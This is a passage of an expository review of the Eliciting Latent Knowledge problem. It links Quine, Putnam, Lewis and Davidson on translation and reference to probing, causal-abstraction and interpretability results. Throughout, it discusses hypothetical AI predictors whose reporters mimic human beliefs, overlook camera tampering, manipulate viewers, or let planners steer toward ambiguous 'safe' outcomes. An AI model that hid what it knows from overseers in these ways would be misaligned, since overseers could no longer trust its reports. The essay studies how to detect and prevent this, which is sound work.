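| Is its mass more than 6 kg? | No | No | No |

Cases in the middle row rarely come up in everyday life. For a car moving at 30 metres per second, the two masses differ by about five parts in a million billion, so almost any question a Newtonian might ask about the car gets the same answer under both readings. This is a problem for a rival view, held by the philosopher Paul Feyerabend and described in *Meaning spaces*, that a word like "mass" changes its meaning when the theory changes, so the old and new theories are about different things. Taken strictly, that view would leave a reporter with no answer to any Newtonian question about mass, even a question about the mass of a bag of flour.

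### Asking how an appearance came about

Christiano and colleagues respond to all these cases by keeping to the narrow version of ELK, which counts only unambiguous errors. They also suggest training the reporter with a loss that ignores ambiguous differences. Developers could generate two answers to a question and give the first a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than the second, and 0 otherwise. A reporter would then receive a loss of 0 for either answer about the diamond dust.

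Ignoring borderline cases would be reckless if they could include disasters, which is why the causal questions matter. Suppose the camera shows people living happily. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs and a working camera recorded their lives. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or at automata built to look like people. The people might be actors trained to seem happy, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. Each of these could produce the same video, but only because somebody did extra work to make it match. A moving picture, for example, can show almost anything, so somebody must have tried hard to make it show people going about their normal business.

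The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary story from the alternatives, which might involve technologies that people don't know about, but it doesn't have to describe those alternatives in detail. This seems better than asking whether a label applies. For example, whether somebody rebuilt a chair between 7:05 and 7:06 is a question of fact, even if people disagree about whether the rebuilt chair is the same chair.

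### How far back the causes go

Christiano and colleagues expect questions about the strawberry to lead eventually to one with a clear answer. If it is unclear whether the thing on the plate is a strawberry, one can ask whether it came from a strawberry plant. The AI might have assembled the plant too, with the correct DNA, so one can then ask whether the plant grew from a seed, and whether that seed came from an earlier plant. The questions end at a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

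This works for strawberries because they have ancestors, but a newly invented drug has none, and its causal history leads back to a design process that people may not understand. An unusual history also isn't necessarily bad. Some Parkinson's patients have an implant that stimulates parts of the brain to reduce tremors, which is similar to a tiny computer controlling their neurons. So the reporter's answer is a warning that people still have to interpret. If AI systems did much of the world's farming and medicine, such warnings would apply to a large share of ordinary things and be less useful for identifying the dangerous ones.

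Each step back also needs its own translation. In the human net, an arrow runs from "strawberry plant" to "strawberry", and the reporter has to find something in the predictor that corresponds to that arrow. *ontology identification* considers the similar idea of defining diamonds for an AI as the causes of pictures of diamonds. It notes that one can look for causes inside a Bayes net but not inside an arbitrary program that predicts well. It also raises an objection, which it credits to Christiano. Suppose an AI is advanced enough to model distant superintelligences, and one of them predictably runs simulations of AIs that can't tell themselves apart from this one. Then the most probable cause of the AI's camera images could be anything the superintelligence chooses. The scenario is exotic, but it shows that a reporter could trace a picture to its "cause" in the predictor's terms and still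 not arrive at a diamond.

### Consent and manipulation

People judge consent partly by how it came about, so asking about causes should help determine whether someone consented. A reporter's answers could show whether a patient signed a form because somebody threatened her. But suppose every sentence of the doctor's explanation was true, and an AI chose each one because it predicted that those words would get the patient to sign. The reporter's answers could perhaps show how the AI chose the words, but people might still disagree about whether the patient consented freely, and more facts about causes wouldn't settle the disagreement.

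Manipulation can be harder to detect than this. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who only wants more paperclips in the world. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and spends all day making them. Looking back over those five years, the viewer notices nothing wrong. Narrow ELK wouldn't flag the advertisement, because it can't distinguish noise in the environment from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

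They propose to deal with this separately, using the fact that such outcomes are rare unless someone selects for them. Suppose that the viewer could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements and had no prior preference among them. After seeing any of 999 of them, the viewer's future self would think a life of making paperclips is absurd. If the AI consults all 1,000 possible future selves instead of only the one who will exist, the self persuaded by the marketer's advertisement gets only 0.1% of the weight, and nobody has to understand how that advertisement worked.

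The same rule goes wrong when the good outcome is rare. Christiano and colleagues suppose that most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad without any obvious sign. An average over atmospheres would then favour the opinions of mad people over those of people breathing normal air. Christiano and colleagues would correct for this by favouring, as a default, the conditions to which humans are adapted. The rule also relies on answers about what would have happened under other advertisements, which the predictor may never have computed. It would also miss manipulation that is common, because if all 1,000 advertisements pushed the viewer the same way, the average would too.

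### Starting from the borders

Earlier researchers treated unfamiliar cases as central because they wanted to give goals to agents whose ontologies would change. De Blanc's method translates an agent's goal by searching for a map from the new states to the old ones, and another map back, so that each model can stand in for the other. If the agent translates a state into the old model, predicts one step there and translates the result back, it should get as close as possible to the new model's prediction. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

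The agent's goal was to stand at the right-hand end of the corridor, which turned out to have five locations instead of four. The method mapped each end to the corresponding old end, so the goal carried over as hoped. But it mapped the middle location to the old second location with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. If the goal had been to stand in the second location, the agent would have valued the middle one at about half the full reward. The method always produces a number, but nothing in either model shows that the designers would have wanted half.

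Christiano and colleagues add that this method fails when somebody tampers with the sensors. Suppose the world is in state X, but the tampering makes it look like state Y to people. Mapping X to Y reproduces exactly what people expect, so the method selects that mapping, and the result is a human simulator.

*Ontology identification* illustrates the problem with an AI that can consider only universes built from classical atoms. Its designers define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. When experiments reveal quantum physics, the AI can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation open to it is that a giant computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. The AI then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer.

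Common sense would redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons, which the article calls "utility rebinding". Rebinding also requires deciding whether carbon-14 counts, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once people think of minds as made up of parts, they can list what chimpanzees have, such as a smaller frontal cortex and some empathy, and what they lack, such as recursive language. The list doesn't determine how much to care about a chimpanzee, so in cases like this, translating a concept into a finer ontology partly means deciding what matters.

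The researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for a related problem, in which a goal or concept that was clear in one model becomes ambiguous in a better one. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes happiness as a bundle of features that usually occur together, including smiles, a sense of well-being, certain brain chemicals and saying "I am happy" in surveys. An AI that learned about happiness from ordinary life would need to know which feature matters most only once it could produce smiles without well-being. Christiano and colleagues call model splintering the "other half" of ontology identification and explicitly set it aside.

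### Plans that seek out unclear cases

Ignoring border cases is riskier when a planner uses the reporter's answers. Suppose one plan in 10,000 ends in a border case that the reporter labels "safe". A plan picked at random would almost never be one of these, but a search through a million plans would find about a hundred. If the reporter labels a diamond ground to dust "safe", and the dust takes less effort to guard than the intact diamond, the search may favor plans that grind the diamond.

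A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* suggests letting the reporter answer "ambiguous" and having the planner accept only a definite yes. The planner would then steer towards worlds in which the diamond is clearly safe. Christiano and colleagues think narrow ELK may be enough for a similar reason. If the future is going well, nobody should have to wonder whether people are alive and healthy, so an ambiguous answer is a sign that something has gone wrong. They would leave the harder questions to people's wiser future selves.

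This remedy depends on the reporter recognising when a case has become ambiguous. *Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that a reporter can't do this without knowing a lot about human values. In one example, surgery turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's body works perfectly, but it can't digest any food on Earth, so it starves. Mirror-imaging a diamond would do no harm, and neither would turning the dog round. The reporter would have to recognise that "healthy" stops being a safe description only in the first case.

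In a more formal version of the argument, suppose a method takes people's answers to easy cases and finds a reporter whose "yes" answers are all correct and include at least one new case. Developers can add the new cases to the easy ones and run the method again. If they can always find a predictor that computes something useful about the remaining cases, the process stops only when the reporters answer every case correctly. The labels were all answers to factual questions about things like diamonds, so it is puzzling how the method could have learned enough about human values to extend concepts that far, or to stop at the right point.

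This argument doesn't prove impossibility, and the write-up doesn't claim that it does. It doesn't show that repeating the process would ever reach that end point. Another commenter points out that ambiguous cases were supposed to be excluded from the start. If they are excluded, the method never has to extend a concept, but if they are included, it is no longer plausible that a suitable predictor always exists. The dog example is also less puzzling than it seems, because "Will the dog be able to eat?" has a clear answer that the predictor could give. The danger is that nobody thinks to ask that question. A planner that avoided every kind of change people hadn't considered would be safer but would have to give up many useful plans.

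### Why a correct translation should exist

Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say why the translating functions should exist, and the border cases make this harder to ignore. Their informal account translates from the predictor's net to reality and then from reality to the human's net. Newtonian mass shows how this can fail to determine a single function. Newton's predictions were good because his "mass" corresponded closely to rest mass, but it corresponded just as closely to relativistic mass at the speeds he could observe. The second step therefore has two equally good versions, which disagree about fast particles.

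Christiano and colleagues reply that they don't need a general answer to start work. They can build counterexamples in which the right behaviour is clear, as it is in the Game of Life. If a proposal survived all of those, they could look for cases in which it wasn't clear what the reporter should do. This approach is sensible as long as the clear cases really are clear, but the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that even ordinary words can have incompatible translations that fit all the evidence equally well.

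## Indeterminacy of translation and radical interpretation

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist translating the language of a people no outsider has met. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" on other occasions and notes whether the speaker agrees. The linguist also has to guess which reply means yes. If the usual replies are "Evet" and "Yok", the linguist can repeat the speaker's own remarks back and see which reply is more common, since that one probably signals agreement.

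Quine calls this radical translation. The linguist's only evidence is what speakers say, or would say, in response to light, sound and other sensory stimulation. A sentence's stimulus meaning for a speaker is the set of stimulations that would prompt agreement, paired with the set that would prompt disagreement. The sets contain stimulations rather than rabbits because a counterfeit rabbit could produce the same pattern of light on the eye as a real one. In the SmartVault, a diamond and a convincing film of a diamond likewise prompt the same answer from someone watching the screen. A reporter that matched only stimulus meanings would therefore be a human simulator.

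### Rabbits and rabbit stages

Matching stimulus meanings shows when speakers would agree to "Gavagai" as a whole sentence, but not which things the word applies to. It could apply to rabbits, rabbit stages (brief stretches of a rabbit's existence), parts still attached to a rabbit, the single scattered object made up of all rabbits, or the abstract property of rabbithood. Anyone who points to one of these also points to the others.

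The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, since a rabbit seen twice is one rabbit but two stages. But the linguist must first translate the phrase for "is the same as", and here too there is a choice:

| | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | rabbit stage |
| Phrase linking two gavagais | is the same as | is a stage of the same animal as |
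| What a speaker agrees to after seeing one rabbit twice | This rabbit is the same as that one | This stage is a stage of the same animal as that one |

Both sentences in the last row are true, so the speaker's agreement doesn't favour either manual. Quine calls such pairings of words and constructions analytical hypotheses. The linguist needs them because a language has infinitely many sentences and most can't be checked against anything present.

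Quine concludes that two translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, each ruling out translations that the other gives. Their translations of a sentence might even have opposite truth values, as long as no stimulation would prompt agreement with either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that, on Quine's thesis, nothing objective in the world makes one translation the right one, so the problem is not just a lack of evidence.

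Some translations are firmer than others. If adding a word to any short sentence makes speakers reject what they accepted and accept what they rejected, the word means "not". At the other extreme, a translator of "Neutrinos lack mass" would have to coin words or stretch old ones. "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" is much closer to the "not" case, because people can open the vault and look.

Quine never produces two complete rival manuals, because making the second would be as much work as making the first. In *Replies*, Quine (1968) discusses with approval a smaller example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Mathematicians can define numbers as sets in more than one way. If each number is the set of all smaller numbers, 3 is {0, 1, 2}. If each number after zero contains only the number before it, 3 is {2}. Both definitions preserve all of arithmetic, but "1 is a member of 3" is true under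 the first and false under the second.

Quine agrees with Harman that the illustration is limited, because sentences like this had no clear truth value before anyone defined numbers as sets. In this respect they resemble the question about diamond dust, which narrow ELK excludes. It would be a more serious problem for ELK if two equally good translations gave opposite answers to a question that has a clear answer, but the example of numbers doesn't show that this can happen.

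### Reinterpreting every word together

In his 1968 essay *Ontological Relativity*, Quine used proxy functions, which replace each object with a stand-in, to support the part of his indeterminacy thesis that concerns reference. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls this Quine's favourite argument for the view that nothing settles what words refer to.

As a small invented example, suppose the vault contains only a diamond, a camera and a guard. Let the camera stand in for the diamond, the guard for the camera, and the diamond for the guard. Then reinterpret every name and predicate to match:

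| Expression | Ordinary reading | Reading with stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the camera |
| "the camera" | the camera | the guard |
| "the guard" | the guard | the diamond |
| "sparkles" applies to | the diamond | the camera |
| "watches" applies to | guard and diamond; camera and diamond | diamond and camera; guard and camera |

"The diamond sparkles" is true on the ordinary reading because "sparkles" applies to the diamond. It is also true on the second reading, where "the diamond" refers to the camera and "sparkles" applies to the camera. "The guard watches the diamond" stays true because the pair (diamond, camera) is on the new list for "watches". "The camera sparkles" stays false.

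This works for any number of objects. Let π be the function that gives each object its own stand-in. If a name refers to an object a and a predicate applies to the members of a set F, the new reading assigns π(a) to the name and the set of stand-ins for F's members to the predicate. Since no two objects share a stand-in, π(a) is in the new set exactly when a is in F, so the sentence that applies the predicate to the name keeps its truth value. "Something sparkles" keeps its truth value too, because the new set has members exactly when the old one does. The same is true of sentences built with "and", "or", "not" and "all".

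This kind of indeterminacy is nearly harmless for ELK. If a thief takes the diamond, "The diamond is on the pedestal" becomes false under both readings, so a reporter gives the owners the same answer either way. Trouble arises only when somebody mixes the readings. For example, if "the diamond" refers to the camera while "sparkles" keeps its ordinary meaning, "The diamond sparkles" is false. A developer who labels one feature at a time could make a mistake like this, but testing the features together would reveal it.

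### Putnam's argument and cheap truth

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, directs a related argument at the idea that even a perfect scientific theory could be false. In outline:

1. Take an ideal theory, which makes no false predictions and has every other virtue that scientists look for. It is at least consistent.
2. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that any consistent theory in first-order logic (the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not") has a model. In this sense, a model is a collection of objects, with an assignment of names and predicates to them, that makes every sentence of the theory true.
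3. Replace the objects in the model that correspond to observable things with those things themselves. Every sentence about what people can observe now comes out right too.
4. The theory is therefore true under an interpretation that meets every demand of observation and theory. If only those demands fix what words refer to, there is no sense in which the theory could still be false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* lists further assumptions in a standard version of the argument, including that the world is infinite and that the theory implies this. The argument doesn't apply directly to a trained network, because a network isn't a theory in first-order logic. But Putnam extends it to the idea that the brain is a computer with an internal language. The program for using that language refers only to what is inside the computer, and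 he asks how its symbols could then come to stand for things outside.

A forum post on ELK adapts the argument to reporters. It treats people's labelled answers as a set of sentences and the predictor's network as the collection of objects. Training then searches for an interpretation of the network that makes the answers true, and the post warns that this is easy to achieve. Suppose a predictor has 1,000 features, each on or off at random, and people have labelled six videos "safe" or "stolen". Each feature has a 1/64 chance of matching all six labels, so about 16 features will match by luck, and a reporter could take any of them to mean "stolen".

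More labels soon eliminate these accidents. After 20 videos, the expected number of lucky features is about 0.001. But no number of labels will rule out a reporter that works out what the labeller would say and then constructs an interpretation of the network under which that answer is true. It looks like a translator but gives the answers of a human simulator. The word "translation" can therefore mislead, since a reporter can read the predictor's whole state and still let the labeller's beliefs determine what it finds there.

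Putnam himself avoids the problem by denying that a language whose use is fully specified still needs an interpretation. On his view, people understand a language by mastering ways of verifying its sentences, and it is trivial that "cat" refers to cats. This does not make the human simulator the correct translator, because the simulator applies people's methods of judging only to the video. The methods Putnam has in mind belong to a whole community, can develop over time, and include walking into the vault and testing the stone.

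### Causes and natural properties

The obvious reply to Putnam is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. In a version he takes from Gareth Evans, a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that contain it. This rules out interpretations on which "cat" refers to things nobody has had contact with. But the causal chain from a cat to a belief about cats has many links, and the dominant cause of most people's beliefs about electrons may be textbooks. Evans therefore restricted which kinds of causal chain count.

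ELK has the same difficulty, with the screen in place of the textbook. A diamond reflects light, the camera turns the light into a signal, the screen shows a picture, and a labeller answers "yes". The diamond and the picture both cause the label. A causal theory supports the direct translator only if it explains why "diamond" refers to the earlier cause, the diamond, rather than to the picture.

Putnam objects more generally that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". The word "causes" also needs an interpretation, and some unintended interpretation will make the causal theory true along with everything else. David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that this misstates the proposal, which is that the causal connection itself fixes reference, whether or not anyone has a theory of it. Lewis seems right. A developer who requires a reporter to depend on a certain activation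 has constrained the reporter's computation, and reinterpreting the word "depend" doesn't remove that constraint.

Lewis preferred a different constraint, which he had introduced in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). It distinguishes properties that mark real similarities between things from gerrymandered ones, such as being a diamond before 2030 or a glass bead afterwards. On this view, a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use reasonably well. This excludes most permutations, because their stand-ins have nothing in common beyond the function that picked them out. The constraint assumes that classes are real and that some are natural and others arbitrary, a position that van Fraassen (1997), in an article also called *Putnam's Paradox*, names "anti-nominalism".

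Naturalness resembles the penalty on description length that failed earlier, but it applies to the property that the reporter's answers track rather than to the reporter's program. Lewis suggested measuring a property's naturalness by the length of its definition in terms of the most basic natural properties. "There is a diamond" needs a definition of diamond, while "a person watching this video would believe there is a diamond" needs definitions of persons and beliefs, which would be far longer. Naturalness should therefore favour the direct translator even where a penalty on program length favours the simulator.

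Nobody can compute it for a trained network. Developers would need to know which property a reporter's answers track, even when they can't check those answers, and that is most of the original problem. People might also have no words for some properties that are natural for the predictor.

### Charity and rationality

Quine advises translators to suspect their translation before they attribute an absurd belief to a speaker. Donald Davidson made this principle of charity central in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). His interpreter looks for a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence is true. A theory for German would entail that "Es regnet" is true when someone says it if and only if it is raining near the speaker at the time. The interpreter's evidence is which sentences speakers hold true and in what circumstances.

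Someone holds a sentence true because of both what it means and what they believe, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson therefore assumes that speakers are mostly right and looks for meanings that fit the whole pattern of sentences they hold true. In his holism, the evidence supports a theory of the language as a whole, so the interpreter can treat one odd remark as a mistake.

Charity excludes interpretations that make speakers wrong about nearly everything, but not those produced by proxy functions, which leave every true sentence true. Davidson accepted this and compared the remaining choice to recording temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the numbers differ but describe the same facts.

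In ELK, applying the principle of charity requires choosing whose beliefs to assume are true. If developers assume that the labellers are right, they will choose an interpretation of the predictor that agrees with the labellers even when the labellers are wrong. If they assume that the predictor is right, they should prefer the direct translator, because the human simulator attributes a false belief to the predictor whenever a hacked camera fools people. However, developers could see this only if they knew the truth in the cases they can't label.

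Lewis's constraints in his own *Radical Interpretation* (1974) are more helpful here. He asks how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what Karl believes, desires and means. One constraint is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does. Another is that his beliefs should be reasonable given his history and evidence, whether or not they are true.

Suppose the predictor receives a plan that includes a command to replay last night's footage, and its internal state changes in a way that produces a perfectly steady picture. A belief that the camera is working normally fits neither the evidence nor the later steps of the computation. Developers could therefore reject an interpretation that attributed this belief to the predictor, even if they didn't know what happened to the diamond. But they would have to understand the command, and Christiano and colleagues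 are worried about cases in which nobody understands it.

Lewis doubted that two very different interpretations could satisfy all the constraints perfectly. If someone proved otherwise, he said, he would conclude that philosophers hadn't yet found all the constraints. He presented this as a creed, and it doesn't help a developer who needs a complete list of constraints.

Evans tried to refute the rabbit example itself in *Identity and Predication* (1975) by looking at how words combine. Suppose speakers accept "white" and "gavagai" together for a white rabbit but not for a brown rabbit with a white foot. If "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part", they should accept the combination for the brown rabbit too, because its foot is a white rabbit part. A defender of Quine can reinterpret "white" as "part of a white animal", but speakers also use "white" for paper and clouds, so this requires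 further adjustments elsewhere. Evans thought a theory of meaning should explain why speakers use words as they do, which these adjustments don't do.

His argument doesn't rule out a permutation that reinterprets every word at once, but it is a good test for interpretations of a network. The addition feature that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active in sums, astronomical tables and citations. Unlike "a journal's volume and year", the interpretation "numbers ending in 6 and 9" explains what the feature does in all three contexts.

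### Logging a machine's thoughts

David Chalmers connects this literature with AI in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that interpreting a system should include identifying its propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting to win a game. The central challenge he sets is "thought logging", or building a tool that records all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. He treats this as a form of radical interpretation in which the interpreter starts from facts about the system's algorithm and environment.

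A thought log would help greatly with ELK, since the owners could search it for thefts. Chalmers finds present methods inadequate. Probes have the limits already described. A sparse autoencoder mostly finds concepts, and a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't show whether the model believes, doubts or imagines something about the bridge. A model's written reasoning is in sentences, but these may not match the reasoning that produced its answer.

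Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein ask what would justify calling an internal representation a belief in the first place. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements, which come partly from the way decision theorists measure people's beliefs:

- accuracy: the representation is usually right about matters where one would expect the model to have true beliefs
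- coherence: it respects logical relations, so that a high probability for a statement goes with a low one for its negation
- uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects
- use: the model relies on it to produce its output

These standards resemble Davidson's and Lewis's constraints, but researchers can test the last standard by intervening on the network. The standards exclude features that match the labels by luck, since these will fail on new subjects, and probes that read something the model never uses.

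These criteria are less able to exclude a representation of what people believe. Keeping track of popular opinion helps a language model predict what people write, which is what it learns to do. This representation would be accurate wherever people are right, roughly as coherent as their beliefs, available on every subject, and in constant use. Testing it on common misconceptions would expose it. But if the model represents what the *best-informed* people believe, the test would have to use facts that nobody knows.

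### What inspection can settle

Developers have far more evidence than the linguist. They can read every activation, rerun the predictor on altered inputs, and switch features on or off. Quine would not let the linguist look inside a speaker's head even if it were feasible, because he wants to avoid "idiosyncratic neural routings" and study the usage that a community teaches and checks. The owners of the vault are interested in one particular machine, so they should examine its individual wiring.

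Suppose a feature is active in every training video of a theft, and the thieves in those videos always opened the door at night. The feature might mean "theft" or "door open at night". Developers can run the predictor on a plan in which a guard opens the door at night and leaves the diamond alone. If the feature stays off, they can drop the "door open at night" reading. They can then force the feature on and see whether the predicted video shows an empty pedestal. With enough such tests, they may find that the feature stays on during a camera hack and only its effect on the picture disappears, which ordinary question and answer would not have shown them.

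The linguist Noam Chomsky objected early on that Quine had only rediscovered the familiar fact that evidence never proves a theory, even in physics. Physicists adopt tentative theories anyway, and Chomsky saw no reason why linguists shouldn't do the same. Quine answered that indeterminacy of translation is an additional problem, because someone who knew every truth about nature, observable or not, would still find rival translations equally good. If he is right, reading all of a network's activations won't remove the indeterminacy.

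In his reply, Quine asserts this conclusion more than he argues for it. He comes closest to an argument about mechanisms in *Word and Object*, where he considers a bilingual speaker. He grants that a sentence and its translation correspond to the same state in the speaker's brain, but says that a second bilingual could have a different pairing and still speak both languages in exactly the same way. This shows that one person's brain can't make a translation correct for everyone, but not that two conflicting descriptions of what one brain represents could be equally good.

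The human simulator isn't an example of Quine's indeterminacy. In the proofs by Friedl and colleagues, it can arise even though every variable has an agreed name. When someone hacks the camera, there is still a fact about where the diamond is, and the simulator gets it wrong. More evidence about the predictor can in principle expose that mistake.

Inspecting the network still leaves some choices between translations. The permutation of diamond, camera and guard changes nothing in the network, so no experiment on the network can rule it out. Experiments also can't show whether the feature means "theft" or "removal without permission" if the predictor never distinguishes the two. That depends partly on what the owners mean by "theft", as in other borderline cases.

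The larger remaining choice is what may count as a translation. Someone has to decide how complicated the mapping from activations to sentences may be, whether it must be the same for every input, and whether the activations it reads must affect the predictor's output. The activations don't determine these rules, so the indeterminacy has moved to the choice of mapping. This indeterminacy would threaten ELK if two mappings that obeyed all reasonable rules gave opposite answers about whether a diamond had been stolen. None of Quine's or Putnam's examples is such a case, but the rules matter a great deal, because theorems show that with no restriction on the mapping, one network can fit a vast range of interpretations.

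## Proofs and experiments in which many readings fit one network

Researchers first encountered the problem of unrestricted mappings with probes. If a network's activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from them, so a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the network had computed the answer.

### Probes that learn the answer themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The network had no reason to learn these labels, so a probe should get them right only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model of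 the time:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly anything, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

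The measure itself assumes that the activations can't already contain the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this after a prompting method scored 74% on random labels, although other tests had suggested that the method was highly selective. Researchers still use more careful versions of control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore trains controls on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes beat these controls.

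For ELK, high selectivity would be only mildly reassuring. A human simulator could easily pass a control task, because it applies a general method or reads a feature that tracks what people believe, rather than memorising labels.

### Attributing an algorithm to a network

Interventions are a stricter test than accuracy. In causal abstraction, researchers say a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network.

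Suppose the algorithm is schoolbook addition and the variable is the carry. The sum 38 + 47 has a carry of 1, and 21 + 13 has a carry of 0. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on 38 + 47, but set the carry to its value for 21 + 13. The algorithm now outputs 75 instead of 85.
2. Record the network's activations h for both sums. Apply an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activations as new variables z = φ(h).
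3. Take z for 38 + 47, and replace the variables matched to the carry with those from 21 + 13.
4. Convert the result back to activations with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish. It passes if it outputs 75.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If they always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under φ. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that agreement under interventions alone doesn't show where the network represents a variable, so the usual definition also gives each variable a separate block of z. In practice, researchers often restrict φ to rotations and use gradient descent to find one that makes the swaps work.

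### What happens without a restriction

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They make five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer
- in every layer, some activations lead to each possible output
- the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers
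- the network solves the task

They prove that every algorithm for the task is then a causal abstraction of the network under some φ, at least for swaps between values that real inputs produce.

The addition example shows roughly why. φ can rewrite each activation as a carry and a code for the whole sum, because different sums have different activations. In normal operation, 38 + 47 always comes with a carry of 1, so φ can match the combination of "38 + 47" and a carry of 0 to any unused activation, including one from which the network outputs 75. If φ does this for every such combination, every swap has the right effect, whether or not the network ever computes a carry. But φ then has to contain all the right answers, so φ itself performs the algorithm, much as the labelling does in the argument that a waterfall plays chess.

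The theorem shows only that such a φ exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They gave Pythia language models sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm they tried to fit to the models checks the order of the names and then picks the right one. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet when φ was a reversible neural network, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models of every size with random weights. The largest model began to do the task around step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer φ fitted almost perfectly at every stage. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only when training was complete.

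These maps no longer fit well when the test sentences used names that were not in φ's training data. In a separate task about comparing pairs of objects, one of three algorithms never did better than about 50%, whichever kind of map the researchers used. They suspect their φ was too small.

The result leaves researchers with no principled way to choose a limit between allowing only linear maps and allowing any map. Allowing only linear maps may miss whatever a network represents in some other way, while allowing any map means that passing the test shows nothing.

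### Counting the readings of a small network

Even with strict rules for what counts as a reading, there can be a great many of them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Simpler logic gates can produce this in different ways, such as:

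- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right output when everything else is deleted, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate that fits the neurons feeding into it. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms and searched for places in the network where every swap had the right effect. They found 159 such placements, including some for each algorithm.

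One reason for the large numbers is that the threshold for counting a neuron's activation as "true" can be set at different points. Suppose the activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on, and 1 when both are on. With a threshold of 0.25, the neuron computes "or", but with a threshold of 0.75 it computes "and".

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't always narrow the explanations to one.

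These counts are less of a problem for ELK than they seem, because both readings of the example neuron are correct. Its activation shows whether either input is on and also whether both are. The readings are rival accounts of *how* the network reaches its output, but a reporter could use either without saying anything false. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that rival explanations are harmless if they all support prediction and control. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly groups alignments that lead to the same interpretation into one class. However, the "exclusive or" network has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so the researchers could check them all. A predictor for the SmartVault would face many situations that nobody had checked, and readings that give the same answers in the checked situations could give different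 answers in the others.

### Searching for truth by its consistency

Developers could do without human labels if networks represented truth in a recognisable way. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues proposed that they do, because a model's beliefs should obey the laws of probability. Their method is called contrast-consistent search.

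It turns each question into two texts, x⁺ and x⁻, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It rescales the activations to remove the obvious difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No". It then trains a linear probe to give each text a probability p of being true. The loss for a pair is the sum of two terms:

- consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- confidence: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

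The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that gives both texts a probability of one half. Here is the loss for some possible outputs on the question about cats:

| p for "Yes" | p for "No" | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
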